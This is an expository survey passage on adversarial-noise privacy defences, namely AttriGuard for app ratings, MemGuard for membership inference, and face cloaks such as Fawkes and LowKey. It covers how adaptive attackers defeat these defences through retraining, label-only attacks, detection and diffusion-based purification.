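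It isn't clear how much this would help. A classifier that gives the same answer whichever four ratings change must rely on evidence that no four ratings can outweigh. Many of these users have rated only 10 or 20 apps, and most apps probably reveal little about where someone lives. Robust training might therefore produce a network that resists AttriGuard mainly by predicting common cities, which is what the protector wants. Or it might produce one that uses weak evidence from many apps, which the ordinary network doesn't use. Only an experiment could settle this, and it would have to include profiles much longer than 23 ratings, because attackers often have far more data.

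### Low-rank denoising and random forests

Instead of making the classifier robust, an attacker can try to remove the noise first. Ratings follow patterns, because people who like one racing game tend to like others. Low-rank denoising uses this by approximating the whole table of users and apps as a product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ W · H

X has one row per user and one column per app. H contains 500 typical rating patterns, and each row of W describes how much of each pattern a user's profile contains. W and H have no negative entries. Multiplying them gives a smoothed profile for each user, which mostly removes ratings that don't fit the user's other tastes. The attacker then trains a neural network on the smoothed profiles.

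Smoothing also removes genuine evidence, so accuracy without noise fell from 39% to 27%. But as the noise budget grew, the smoothing attacker's accuracy declined more slowly than any other attacker's, and above a budget of 3 only the random forest was more accurate. The smoothing attacker's accuracy still approached the 10% baseline.

The random forest's result is more surprising because the forest had no special protection against noise. A forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each looking at different apps, while logistic regression adds up weighted ratings. Noise that shifts a weighted sum past a threshold may change the answer of only some of the trees. In this experiment, an attacker gained more from using a different kind of classifier than from making a neural network robust. The noise would probably have to be larger to work on both forests and networks.

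Jia and Gong acknowledge that there could be a better way to detect the noise. They point out that an attacker who could recognise altered profiles would use a special classifier for those and an ordinary one for the rest. This would avoid the 12-point loss that comes from smoothing everyone's data.

An attacker could look for patterns in the ratings PANDA adds, because it gives every added app five stars and favours the apps with the strongest links to a particular city. The experiment covers a single release of data, but real profiles build up over years, and an attacker with an older copy could see which ratings appeared or vanished when the user installed the software. Chen, Boreli and colleagues described both weaknesses in *On the Effectiveness of Obfuscation Techniques in Online Social Networks* in 2014, four years before AttriGuard. They noted that an attacker can install a protection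 tool to learn which items it recommends, and can watch profiles for sudden changes that don't match earlier inferences.

### Different training data and different substitutes

The attacker and the protector won't normally have the same training data. To test how much this matters, Jia and Gong split the training users into two halves, gave one to each side, and varied how many people appeared in both. At a budget of 4, the attacker's neural network was about 10% accurate when the two sides shared all their data and below 15% when they shared none.

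Having no users in common therefore weakened the defence by less than five percentage points. But both halves came from the same collection, so the test shows only that the noise doesn't depend on particular people. It doesn't cover an attacker who uses more recent ratings or another kind of data. Gong and an earlier co-author had built an attack that uses a person's friends as well as their behaviour, but the AttriGuard paper leaves it out because the defence changes only behaviour. If most of someone's friends live in Boston, such an attack could still infer that the person does too, even after the defence adds a few false app ratings.

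The noise also worked better when it was crafted on the same type of classifier it was used against. Noise crafted on a neural network lowered another neural network's accuracy more than noise crafted on a logistic regression did, although the two networks had hidden layers of different sizes. Crafting it on the neural network took about thirty times as much computing time.

The policy that allowed both adding new ratings and changing existing ones worked best, followed by only adding and then only changing. An average user has rated 0.23% of the apps, so there are far more ratings to add than to change.

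### The cost to recommendations

To measure the damage, Jia and Gong set aside five apps that each user had rated and checked how many of them a standard recommender system would suggest. They compared AttriGuard with four earlier defences, setting each one to bring the attacker close to 10% accuracy:

- BlurMe adds ratings for items that a logistic regression associates with other values of the attribute.
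- ChiSquare, from the 2014 Facebook study, does the same with a statistical measure of association.
- Quantization Probabilistic Mapping groups users into 200 clusters and works with the centre of each cluster.
- A form of local differential privacy randomises each rating, so that any two profiles could plausibly have produced the published one.

AttriGuard changed the fewest ratings and caused the smallest relative loss in the recommender's precision. Unlike AttriGuard, BlurMe and ChiSquare also require the user's real city.

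For most of these methods, changing more ratings made recommendations worse, which supports measuring utility loss by L0 size. ChiSquare, however, changed more ratings than BlurMe but harmed recommendations less, because the apps it added were more like those the user had already rated. *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (2019) criticises earlier defences, including AttriGuard, for equating utility with making few changes, and argues for building the protection into the recommender.

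Users also care which items appear under their name. Chen and colleagues surveyed people about adding films to their profiles to hide their gender or relationship status, and the 158 valid responses showed a preference for popular and well-reviewed films. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024), which compares ways of hiding gender in rating profiles, finds that the choice of items substantially affects the results. It suggests that one method, PerBlur, gave steadier results because it uses a recommender to filter the items it adds. PANDA has no such filter and gives five stars to whichever app moves the score most.

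### Attackers who retrain on protected profiles

The 2014 Facebook study is the clearest evidence that an attacker can weaken this kind of defence by retraining. Chen and colleagues used 1.9 million profiles to infer gender from the films people listed. Their defence added films that were popular with the other sex to a user's list. When only one user did this, the attacker's accuracy fell to 45%. When 10% of users did it and the attacker retrained on the new profiles, accuracy on the protected users rose to 75%, and at 20% of users it reached 85%.

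Retraining worked because the protector always gave the same advice. Once enough men had added the ten films most typical of women, most people listing those films were men, so the films became evidence that a user was male. Choosing at random among films typical of the other sex failed in the same way. Updating the advice as profiles changed helped more, and accuracy stopped rising once about 20% of users took part.

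AttriGuard is less exposed to this because it draws the false answer from p instead of always choosing the opposite of the truth. When the budget doesn't limit the noise, a false link to Chicago is equally likely for someone in Boston and someone in Seattle, so the link alone reveals nothing about the real city. But with a tight budget, the software often leaves the data unchanged, and an attacker who knows this can usually trust the answer. A later section covers attackers who know the exact noise distribution.

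Retraining doesn't have to wait until many people use the tool. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, describe a "probing attack", in which the attacker runs the protection software on people whose attributes are already known and trains a new classifier on the output. They tried this on six defences for motion-sensor data from phones. Each defence had learned to alter the data by training against a classifier of its own. The measure in the table is the share of an attacker's advantage over guessing that survives the defence, so 0% means that the attacker might as well guess:

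| Private attribute | Defence's own classifier | Newly trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0% to 18% | 56% to 66% |
| Identity | 0% to 7% | 31% to 50% |

*PASS* places AttriGuard in the same family but doesn't test it. The comparison is partly reasonable because AttriGuard also uses its own classifier to judge its noise. However, it trains that classifier beforehand, and its noise is a few whole ratings instead of a learned change to an entire signal. The adversarially trained attacker in the app experiment had already tried something very close to a probing attack and failed. The main open question about AttriGuard is whether that attacker would have succeeded with a stronger network and more profiles.

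Results for the other defences vary a lot with the data and with who runs the test. *MaSS* (2024), one of the six, hides chosen attributes in face photographs and other data. In its own test, a classifier retrained on the altered photographs inferred gender with 60% accuracy, compared with 52% for guessing and 98% without protection. It therefore kept 17% of its advantage over guessing, the measure used in the table. When *PASS* tested *MaSS* on a different collection of faces, a newly trained classifier kept 97%. *CLOAK* (2025), which alters sensor data with a diffusion model, reports that a classifier trained on its output inferred gender with only 54% accuracy, close to random guessing. Like AttriGuard's figures, that result comes from the defence's own developers.

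As a remedy, *PASS* replaces each record with a real record from someone else, chosen at random with probabilities that a network has learned. On the motion data, a retrained attacker did no better than chance at inferring gender or identity, while an activity classifier kept 98% of its advantage. A substitute record can preserve whether someone is walking or climbing stairs. Substitution would be much less suitable for app ratings, because good recommendations require a profile that is still mostly the user's own.

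### Versions for text and faces

*Adversary for Social Good* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2023) applies the same idea to tweets and blog posts. Its method, Adv4SG, replaces words with near-synonyms or slightly misspelt versions until a substitute classifier infers the wrong age, gender or region. It changed 1.4 words on average to hide gender in tweets of about 15 words, and 5.2 words to hide age in blog posts of about 61 words. Unlike AttriGuard, Adv4SG requires the true attribute.

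Transfer was less reliable than in the app experiment. At least 81% of the altered texts fooled the network Li and colleagues used to craft them, but only 31% to 77% fooled a network of a different design.

They also gave the inference attacker adversarial training, using altered versions of half the training texts that the network had classified correctly. Adv4SG's success rate barely moved:

| Attribute and source | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
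|---|---|---|
| Region, tweets | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Gender, tweets | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Age, blogs | 82.3% | 76.0% |
| Gender, blogs | 88.6% | 89.9% |

This test favours the protector, which weakens its apparent support for AttriGuard's result. Li and colleagues crafted new texts against the retrained network itself, whereas a real protector would have to rely on transfer, where their results were weaker. They also acknowledge that their inference networks were not very capable and that stronger ones could do more damage.

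Robust training can even make the inference attacker less accurate. *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images* (2021) studied attackers who predict traits from a face photograph and use them to find the person's record in a genetic database. When the attacker trained against fairly strong noise, accuracy at inferring sex fell below random guessing. The paper suggests that limited training data may have caused some of the accuracy losses, so an attacker with many more photographs might avoid them.

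For recommender systems, much of the newer work protects the recommender's internal description of each user instead of the ratings. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train the recommender so that these descriptions have the same distribution for, say, men and women, and a classifier can't use them to tell the groups apart. This harms the recommendations less than altering a finished model does, because the company can use its training data in the process. But users still have to trust the company, which holds the original ratings, whereas Jia and Gong count the social network itself among the possible attackers.

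## MemGuard: adversarial noise on a model's confidence scores

AttriGuard protects facts that others could infer from people's public data. A trained model can also reveal whose records were in its training data. If a hospital trains a model only on cancer patients, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) tried to prevent this by adding adversarial noise to the model's confidence scores.

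### How an attacker infers membership

A classifier offered as an online service often returns its probability for each label, known as a confidence score. Networks tend to be more confident about records they trained on than about new ones, especially if they overfit, meaning that they fit the training data much better than anything else. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record uses this difference to guess whether the model trained on it. The usual attack takes four steps:

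1. Collect data similar to the target's training data, and train an imitation of the target, called a shadow model, on half of it.
2. Run the shadow model on both halves and record its confidence scores.
3. Train a second classifier to tell the scores of members (records the shadow model trained on) from those of non-members.
4. Submit the record of interest to the real model, and run the second classifier on the scores that come back.

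MemGuard adds noise to fool the second classifier. The scores are the public data here, and membership is the private attribute.

### Choosing the noise

The protector, who is the model's owner or someone the owner trusts, alters the scores before the user sees them. As in AttriGuard, the protector doesn't know the attacker's classifier and has to rely on transfer. The protector's own classifier g takes a list of scores s and returns the probability that they belong to a member.

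The altered scores must still be probabilities, and the label with the highest score must stay the same. Jia and colleagues impose the second requirement because even a 1% change in labels might be intolerable in finance or healthcare. The expected L1 size of the noise must also stay within a budget b.

MemGuard aims for g = 0.5, where the classifier's prediction is a random guess. Always flipping the prediction would fail, as with AttriGuard, because an attacker could flip it back. Making the classifier give the same prediction for every record would avoid that, but some records would need noise that breaks the constraints.

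It keeps AttriGuard's two-phase design. Phase I looks for the smallest noise r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₁, subject to g(s + r) = 0.5 and an unchanged top label

Standard attacks would produce lists of numbers that aren't probabilities. MemGuard avoids this by changing the model's logits z and applying softmax afterwards. If e is the change to the logits, gradient descent on e minimises

|h| + c₂ · max(0, lead of the best other label) + c₃ · ‖r‖₁

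Here h is the logit of g, which is zero when g is 0.5. The second term is positive only if another label scores higher than the original one. Each search stops as soon as h changes sign and the predicted label is unchanged. MemGuard then multiplies c₃ by ten to look for smaller noise, and keeps the last noise that met both conditions.

Phase II adds this noise with probability

p = min(b / ‖r‖₁, 1)

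and otherwise returns the true scores. Suppose the true scores are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, with g = 0.95, and Phase I changes them to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The noise has an L1 size of 0.6. With a budget of 0.3, p is 0.5 and g averages 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.725, which still points towards "member". It takes a budget of 0.6 to bring the average down to 0.5.

MemGuard rounds a record's entries and uses a hash of the result, a fixed but random-looking number, to make the random draw. The same record then always gets the same answer, and slightly altered copies usually get the same draw. If MemGuard made a fresh draw for each query, an attacker could submit the same record many times, see both versions of the scores, and calculate p from the distance between them. With a budget of 0.15, p is 0.25, so the version returned a quarter of the time must be the noisy one. The fixed draw also leaves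 about three in four records with a p of 0.25 permanently unprotected, because they always get their true scores.

### Results on three datasets

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on three kinds of data. Location contains the places that about 5,000 people visited, Texas100 contains hospital records, and CH-MNIST contains images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. Half the test records were members, so guessing scores 50%. Without the defence, the attacks reached these accuracies:

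| Attacker's classifier | Location | Texas100 | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 73.0% | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| Neural network, scores rounded to one decimal | 72.9% | 69.2% | 63.0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 64.6% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| Random forest | 73.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| NSH | 81.1% | 74.0% | 58.4% |

NSH, named after its inventors Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, also takes a label as input and trains on 30% of the real members and non-members.

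On Location, a noise budget of about 0.8 reduced every attack to guessing. On CH-MNIST, NSH fell to guessing at about 0.3 and the others at about 0.7. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) later re-tested the defence and found that the best of these attacks scored 50.3% against the defended model on Texas100. The noise also transferred well. Changing the number of layers in the protector's classifier made little difference, and the random forest did no better than the networks.

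An L1 size of 0.8 is large for confidence scores. It can turn a confidence of 95% into 55%, so the user gets the right label but a poor idea of how far to trust it. The other defences in the paper's comparison did worse. Model stacking, which combines several models trained on separate data, also reduced the attacker's accuracy to about 50%, but it changed the predicted label for 18% to 56% of records.

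For adversarial training, the attacker ran Phase I on the shadow model's scores and trained the attack classifier on both the clean and the noisy versions. On Location, this lowered the attack's accuracy by 8 percentage points even before MemGuard added any noise. Once MemGuard added noise, the accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, as it did for the other attacks. Phase I changes the scores of both members and non-members until g rates membership and non-membership as equally likely, so the noisy scores probably held little information that a robust classifier could use.

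*Use the Spear as a Shield* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar defence, developed at about the same time. It changes the scores in steps of random size to push the attacker towards the opposite verdict. On shopping records, it cut an attacker's accuracy from 76% to 51%. If that attacker reversed its verdicts, it would be right only 49% of the time.

### What the correct label gives away

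An attacker who knows a record's true label can ignore the scores. The rule is to guess "member" if the model labels the record correctly and "non-member" if it doesn't. Suppose the model is right on a share a of its training records and a share t of new ones. The rule is then right about a share a of members and 1 − t of non-members, so with equal numbers of each its accuracy is

(a + 1 − t) / 2

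The MemGuard paper gives both shares for its models:

| | Location | Texas100 | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 100.0% | 99.98% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy on new records | 60.32% | 51.59% | 72.0% |
| Membership accuracy of the label rule | 69.8% | 74.2% | 63.5% |
| Best attack in the paper, without MemGuard | 81.1% | 74.0% | 63.3% |

MemGuard never changes the predicted label, so the rule's accuracy is the same at every noise budget. On Texas100 and CH-MNIST, the rule is slightly more accurate than every attack that Jia and colleagues ran on the undefended model. Yeom and colleagues had already described the rule in 2018.

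Song and Mittal ran it on retrained versions of the Location and Texas100 models, along with attacks that compare a simple statistic with a threshold. One uses the probability that the model gives the correct label. Another uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread, which doesn't require the true label. Each cell gives the attack's accuracy without MemGuard, then with it:

| Attack | Location | Texas100 |
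|---|---|---|
| Label rule | 68.7% / 68.7% | 74.2% / 74.2% |
| Probability of the correct label | 76.3% / 69.1% | 79.0% / 74.1% |
| Entropy of the scores | 61.6% / 52.1% | 66.6% / 54.6% |
| Best of the original attacks | 81.1% / 50.1% | 74.0% / 50.3% |

MemGuard seems to remove nearly everything the scores reveal beyond the label. The accuracy of the attack on the correct label's probability falls almost exactly to that of the label rule, and the accuracy of the entropy attack falls close to that of guessing. The figures near 50% in the last row greatly understate the remaining risk, because the same attackers could have done far better by ignoring the scores.

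Song and Mittal blame the weak attackers in MemGuard's original evaluation. Four of the six knew nothing about the defence, and Song and Mittal argue that the other two didn't know exactly how it generated noise. This slightly understates what the adversarially trained attacker knew, because it used MemGuard's own Phase I. Its more serious limitation was that it received only the scores, sorted from highest to lowest, so it couldn't determine whether the top label was correct. Training it to withstand more noise couldn't supply that information.

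### Recovering confidence from labels alone

The label rule treats all correctly labelled records alike. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that an attacker can also distinguish between these records. They describe MemGuard as "confidence masking", by analogy with gradient masking, because the information MemGuard hides is still available elsewhere.

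They start with a linear classifier with two labels, where the confidence score depends only on the input's distance from the boundary, so the size of the smallest noise that changes the label gives the same information as the score. They expected something similar in deep networks, with training records lying further from the boundary than new ones. The attacker can estimate this distance by submitting many randomly altered copies of a record and counting how often the label stays correct.

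In the table, Purchase contains shopping records and Adult contains census data. The last column is the same with or without MemGuard:

| Data | Label rule | Scores, undefended | Scores, MemGuard | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas100 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Location | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Purchase | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Adult | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

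Choquette-Choo and colleagues allowed MemGuard to change the scores in any way that kept the top label, so a better noise algorithm under the same constraint wouldn't have helped.

These attacks used 10,000 queries per record. On CIFAR-10, a more efficient search for the nearest adversarial example needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the attack on undefended scores. Those queries would cost roughly $0.25 per record. Limiting queries per user might slow the attacks, but an attacker can open several accounts.

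Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found another way to avoid the noise. Their attacker asks the target model to label a separate dataset, trains a shadow model on those labels, and checks how well the shadow model fits the record of interest. The shadow model partly reproduces how the target behaves on its training records, but its scores contain none of the protector's noise. On one CIFAR-10 model, this attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 94% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the label rule. Only heavy regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its training data, stopped their attacks reliably, but it could significantly lower the model's accuracy.

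### The price of never changing a label

A hard limit on utility loss also limits what the noise can hide. A larger budget lets MemGuard distort the scores more often, but the labels stay fixed, so the attacker can still use them. To reduce the label rule's accuracy to 50% on Location, the protector would have to return wrong labels for about 40% of the training records, making the model as inaccurate on them as on new records. AttriGuard has the same problem when users let it only add ratings, because their genuine ratings stay visible.

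In fairness to MemGuard, the label rule mostly measures overfitting, and these models overfit badly. The Texas100 model is almost perfect on its training data but right only about half the time on new records. If a model's accuracy were only 5 percentage points lower on new records than on its training data, the rule would score 52.5%. But this means that most of the protection has to come from how the owner trains the model. Choquette-Choo and colleagues conclude that any defence must help to close the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new records.

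The authors could also say that the rule is weak evidence that any particular person is a member. On Location, the shares above imply that a verdict of "member" is right only 62% of the time, while a verdict of "non-member" is always right. *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* (2021) found a similar figure on its own Location model, where 60.3% of "member" verdicts were correct. According to *OSLO* (2024), more elaborate label-only attacks typically require many queries and struggle to identify many members when few false positives are allowed.

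### Testing for the most exposed people

That last defence of MemGuard works for typical records but not for unusual ones. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that an average over a whole dataset is a poor measure of the risk to the person whose record is easiest to identify. When they limited false positives to 0.1% of non-members, their attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network identified 4% of members overall, but its success rate on the most exposed image was 99.9%.

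Measuring each record's risk separately took 20,000 trained models. To reduce the computation, they add 500 deliberately mislabelled images to the data and measure the attack only on those. If someone labels a picture of a cat "truck", a model will usually repeat the mistake only if it has memorised that record. The predicted label then reveals membership, and a defence that leaves predicted labels unchanged does not hide this.

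They used this test on HAMP, a later defence that hides almost everything in the scores except the order of the labels. A standard attack on the scores found 2.1% of ordinary members at the 0.1% limit. An attack that only checked whether the label stayed correct on 18 shifted and mirrored versions of each image found almost three times as many. This label-only attack found 28.5% of the mislabelled images. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) confirmed this result when they repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. So an attacker can expose someone with an unusual record using 18 queries, while making few false accusations.

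Aerni and colleagues also object that researchers compare new defences with badly tuned versions of DP-SGD, a differentially private training method that limits how much any one record can change the model at each step and adds random noise to the update. They tuned DP-SGD to reach 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, using privacy settings so weak that its formal guarantee was meaningless. Even so, other defences of similar accuracy exposed at least 5.5 times as many of the mislabelled or otherwise unusual records as DP-SGD did.

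Modi and colleagues propose removing unusual records during training, before the model memorises them. This discarded 6.5% to 10% of the data in their main experiments. In a separate test, the label-only attack found 28.5% of the mislabelled images under HAMP and 0.95% under their method. This test favours their defence because the filter is likely to remove mislabelled images, though they also tried to design records that the filter would miss. They call privacy measured this way a "moving target", because a better attack can always lower the estimate.

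*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies tokenizers, which split text into pieces for language models and can reveal what text their makers used to build them. Removing the most revealing pieces lowered the score of an attacker unaware of the defence to 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who adapted to the defence scored 0.694, and no defence in the study reduced adaptive attackers to guessing at realistic scale.

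Researchers still propose masking. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2025) protects models that look for security flaws in software by setting the top label's logit to zero and adding noise to the outputs. The defence takes the predicted label from the original logits, so the label rule works equally well with or without it.

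## Attackers who adapt to protective noise in images, text and network traffic

Protective noise has to work against classifiers that don't exist yet, because an inference attacker can keep the data and try again later. The AttriGuard and MemGuard papers tested only a few attackers who knew about the defence. In later work on photographs and written posts, such attackers have more time and better tools, and most of the protection fails.

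### The attacker moves last

The protector has to publish before the inference attacker chooses a classifier. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, describe the contest that follows as a game in rounds:

1. The user adds noise to some new photos and posts them.
2. The attacker copies the photos and adds them to everything collected in earlier rounds.
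3. The attacker trains a recogniser on any part of the collection, using any method known by then.
4. The user may switch to better noise, but only for photos not yet posted.

The attacker has to succeed only once. If a new training method defeats the noise a user added five years ago, the attacker can train on the photos from that time and ignore everything posted since, however good the newer noise is. This works as long as the private fact stays the same. Faces change slowly enough that a recogniser trained on someone's photos at 20 can still identify that person at 30. A list of app ratings probably goes out of date sooner, since people move house and change their tastes.

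The attacker also knows more than the user. The attacker can run a public protection tool on any photos, as in the probing attack on motion-sensor data, but the user never sees the attacker's recogniser and doesn't find out whether the noise worked.

### How face cloaks work

A face recogniser usually contains a feature extractor, a network that turns a photo into a list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person get similar lists. To identify a stranger, the system compares the list for the stranger's photo with the lists for labelled photos and returns the name attached to the closest match. Companies such as Clearview AI have copied billions of labelled photos from the web for this purpose.

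Users can't add noise to a picture from a security camera, but they can add it to the photos they post under their own names. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call this noise a cloak. It is a form of data poisoning, because it corrupts the data from which the attacker builds the recogniser. For each photo x, the software looks for noise d that solves

minimise distance( Φ(x + d), Φ(t) ), subject to a visible change of less than ρ

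Φ is a feature extractor that runs on the user's own computer, and t is a photo of someone else. The software picks the person from a public collection whose features differ most from the user's. It limits the noise with DSSIM, a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of an L2 or L-infinity budget.

The attacker's system then links the user's name with features close to the other person's. A genuine photo of the user has quite different features, so its closest match in the collection is likely to be a third person.

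When both sides had the same extractor, the recogniser never identified the user. With different extractors, the cloaks moved the features much less. Shan and colleagues fixed this by adversarially training the user's extractor with PGD, which brought protection back to at least 95%. So adversarial training can also help the protector, because noise crafted on a robust substitute transfers better. They tested this on three commercial services, using photos of one member of the team. The table shows how often each service failed to identify that person in 32 new photos:

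| Service | No cloak | Cloak from an ordinary extractor | Cloak from a robust extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021, crafts its noise against several extractors at once.

### Retraining on cloaked photos

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they cloaked every photo of one celebrity that was available to the attacker, and they averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The cloaks worked fairly well against WebFace, an older extractor, raising the error rate on new photos of the protected person from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

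An attacker who knew about the tools did much better by running them on photos of 265 other people and briefly training the extractor to give each person's cloaked and uncloaked photos the same name. The recogniser then made no more errors on people who used cloaks than on anyone else. The same extractor also resisted the cloaks in a second collection of celebrity photos without further training.

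Adapting to protective noise is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the noise comes from a known tool and stays fixed after publication. In adversarial training, the noise changes whenever the network does. The robust accuracies on RobustBench therefore understate how well an inference attacker can do against a particular protection tool.

AttriGuard's adversarially trained attacker followed nearly the same procedure and gained nothing. A likely reason is that changing four ratings out of 23 can remove much of the evidence about someone's city, whereas a cloak leaves almost all the visible evidence in the photo.

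The attacker can also train a detector for cloaked photos. One trained on photos of 25 people recognised cloaked photos of other people with 99.8% precision and recall. A detector trained on photos cloaked by Fawkes also recognised LowKey's with 99.4% accuracy, although one trained on LowKey's reached only 71.9% on Fawkes's. The attacker can then discard the cloaked photos and use any others. A single uncloaked photo was enough to weaken the protection considerably. Detection could also draw unwanted attention to people who use cloaks, for example from the police.

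Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention one possible defence against retraining, which is to make each user's noise depend on a secret random choice. Training on one person's noise might then not help an attacker with another's. The researchers know of no tool that works this way, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who waits.

### Waiting for a better recogniser

The first public version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially raised the error rate in these tests only on WebFace, the extractor it had used to craft the noise. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, used a newer extractor and fooled that extractor every time. It also fooled three other established extractors but failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier.

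LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against an extractor that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made from CLIP, an OpenAI network that matches images with captions. After some extra training on faces, this extractor was 92% accurate on the celebrity photos and misidentified LowKey's users only 16% of the time. Neither MagFace nor CLIP was trained to resist cloaks.

People had downloaded Fawkes about 500,000 times by the time version 1.0 came out, and upgrading didn't restore their privacy. When the old version had cloaked half of someone's photos and the new version had cloaked the other half, the extractor that version 1.0 always fooled made errors only 6% of the time, because the attacker could still match new pictures against the older half.

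A separate experiment shows the same decline for ordinary adversarial examples. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues crafted noise of up to 16/255 on four ImageNet networks that were available in 2015, then tested it on networks that came later:

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
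| Vision transformer | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The noise is four times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, yet five years of ordinary progress undid most of its effect. Better recognisers are still vulnerable to some noise, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expect that someone could craft new cloaks to fool CLIP, but those cloaks would not protect photos already online.

### Using two recognisers

A robust classifier usually makes more errors on clean inputs, which might discourage an attacker from using one when few people use noise. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoid this problem by combining an accurate recogniser with a robust one. Their system runs MagFace, the accurate recogniser, first and runs the robust one only if MagFace finds no close match. This happens for fewer than 2% of clean photos.

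This works because a new, uncloaked picture of a user who cloaks their photos doesn't closely resemble any labelled photo in MagFace's features, so MagFace matches it to the nearest one with low confidence. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace on clean photos and kept most of the robust recogniser's resistance to cloaks.

If a person checks the results, the system can return one name from each recogniser. MagFace's first answer was right 96.6% of the time, and one of its first two answers was right only slightly more often, at 96.8%. Pairing MagFace's first answer with the robust recogniser's first answer helped much more, because the two networks make different mistakes.

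The experiments favour the attacker by using tidy portraits of celebrities and having only one person at a time use a cloak. They also disadvantage the attacker, because the main tests count only the first name returned, while the police might accept a list of 50. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against this kind of face recognition, because noise can't protect them. They also worry that the tools do harm by leading cautious people to post photos they would otherwise have kept private.

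### A cloak that doesn't poison the training data

Shan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that Fawkes wasn't future-proof. *Ulixes* (Cilloni, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites the criticism of Fawkes and LowKey as a reason to stop relying on poisoned data. The tool is designed for cases where the attacker already has clean, labelled photos of the user. It adds noise to a new photo so that the attacker can't match it with the old ones.

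Many extractors learn from a triplet loss, which compares a photo a with another photo p of the same person and a photo n of someone else:

L(a, p, n) = max( ‖Φ(a) − Φ(p)‖ − ‖Φ(a) − Φ(n)‖ + m, 0 )

Training lowers this loss until the two photos of the same person are closer together than the photos of different people by at least the margin m. Ulixes swaps p and n and adjusts photo a to lower the new loss, which moves the photo's features away from the user's and towards the other person's. Each step changes a pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, and the process takes less than three seconds on a cheap laptop. Cilloni and colleagues report that Ulixes can reduce recognition accuracy by more than 90% and that it withstands adversarially trained recognisers.

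This solves the problem of old photos, but the attacker can still adapt after scraping a photo, whose noise never changes. The ImageNet experiment suggests that such noise becomes less effective as recognisers improve. Ulixes also can't protect people from cameras they don't control, which was the reason for poisoning the labelled photos.

### Random noise in network traffic

In website fingerprinting, an eavesdropper infers which site someone is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. The protector can send dummy packets but can't delete real ones. The eavesdropper can visit the same sites with the protection switched on, record the traffic and train on it. Randomness has had some success against this retraining.

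Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2020) found in *Mockingbird* that standard adversarial noise failed against an eavesdropper who had trained on traffic containing it. Their defence moves each visit's traffic pattern towards randomly chosen targets instead of following the classifier's gradient, which makes the noise harder to learn. It cut an adversarially trained attacker's accuracy from 98% to between 42% and 58%, but used 58% more bandwidth.

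That is a heavy burden to accept for protection that still fails about half the time. The protector can improve the noise before the next visit, but an eavesdropper who kept old recordings can run a newer classifier on them.

### Cleaning the noise off

Without retraining anything, an attacker can try to remove the noise first, which researchers call purification. The simplest tools are image filters. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths out fine patterns but keeps edges sharp. A guided filter then restores some of the original structure.

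DiffPure cleans photos with a diffusion model. It first adds random noise to the protected photo x′:

x″ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · z

Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a sets how much of the photo remains. With a = 0.9, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is large enough to mask most protective noise. The diffusion model then removes the random noise in small steps. It has learned what ordinary photos look like, so it tends to restore the face without the crafted pattern. Too much random noise would change the face as well. GrIDPure, a later version, reduces this risk by applying a milder treatment several times to overlapping squares of the image.

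*Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested purification against tools meant to stop people from generating fake pictures of someone. DreamBooth, a popular technique, trains an image generator on a few photos of a person so that it can produce new pictures of them. Anti-DreamBooth adds noise to the photos to spoil this training. It alternates between training its own copy of the generator on the photos and using PGD to find noise that raises the copy's loss. SimAC and DisDiff refine the same idea, and HF-ADB puts stronger noise into the finest details, where it should be harder to remove.

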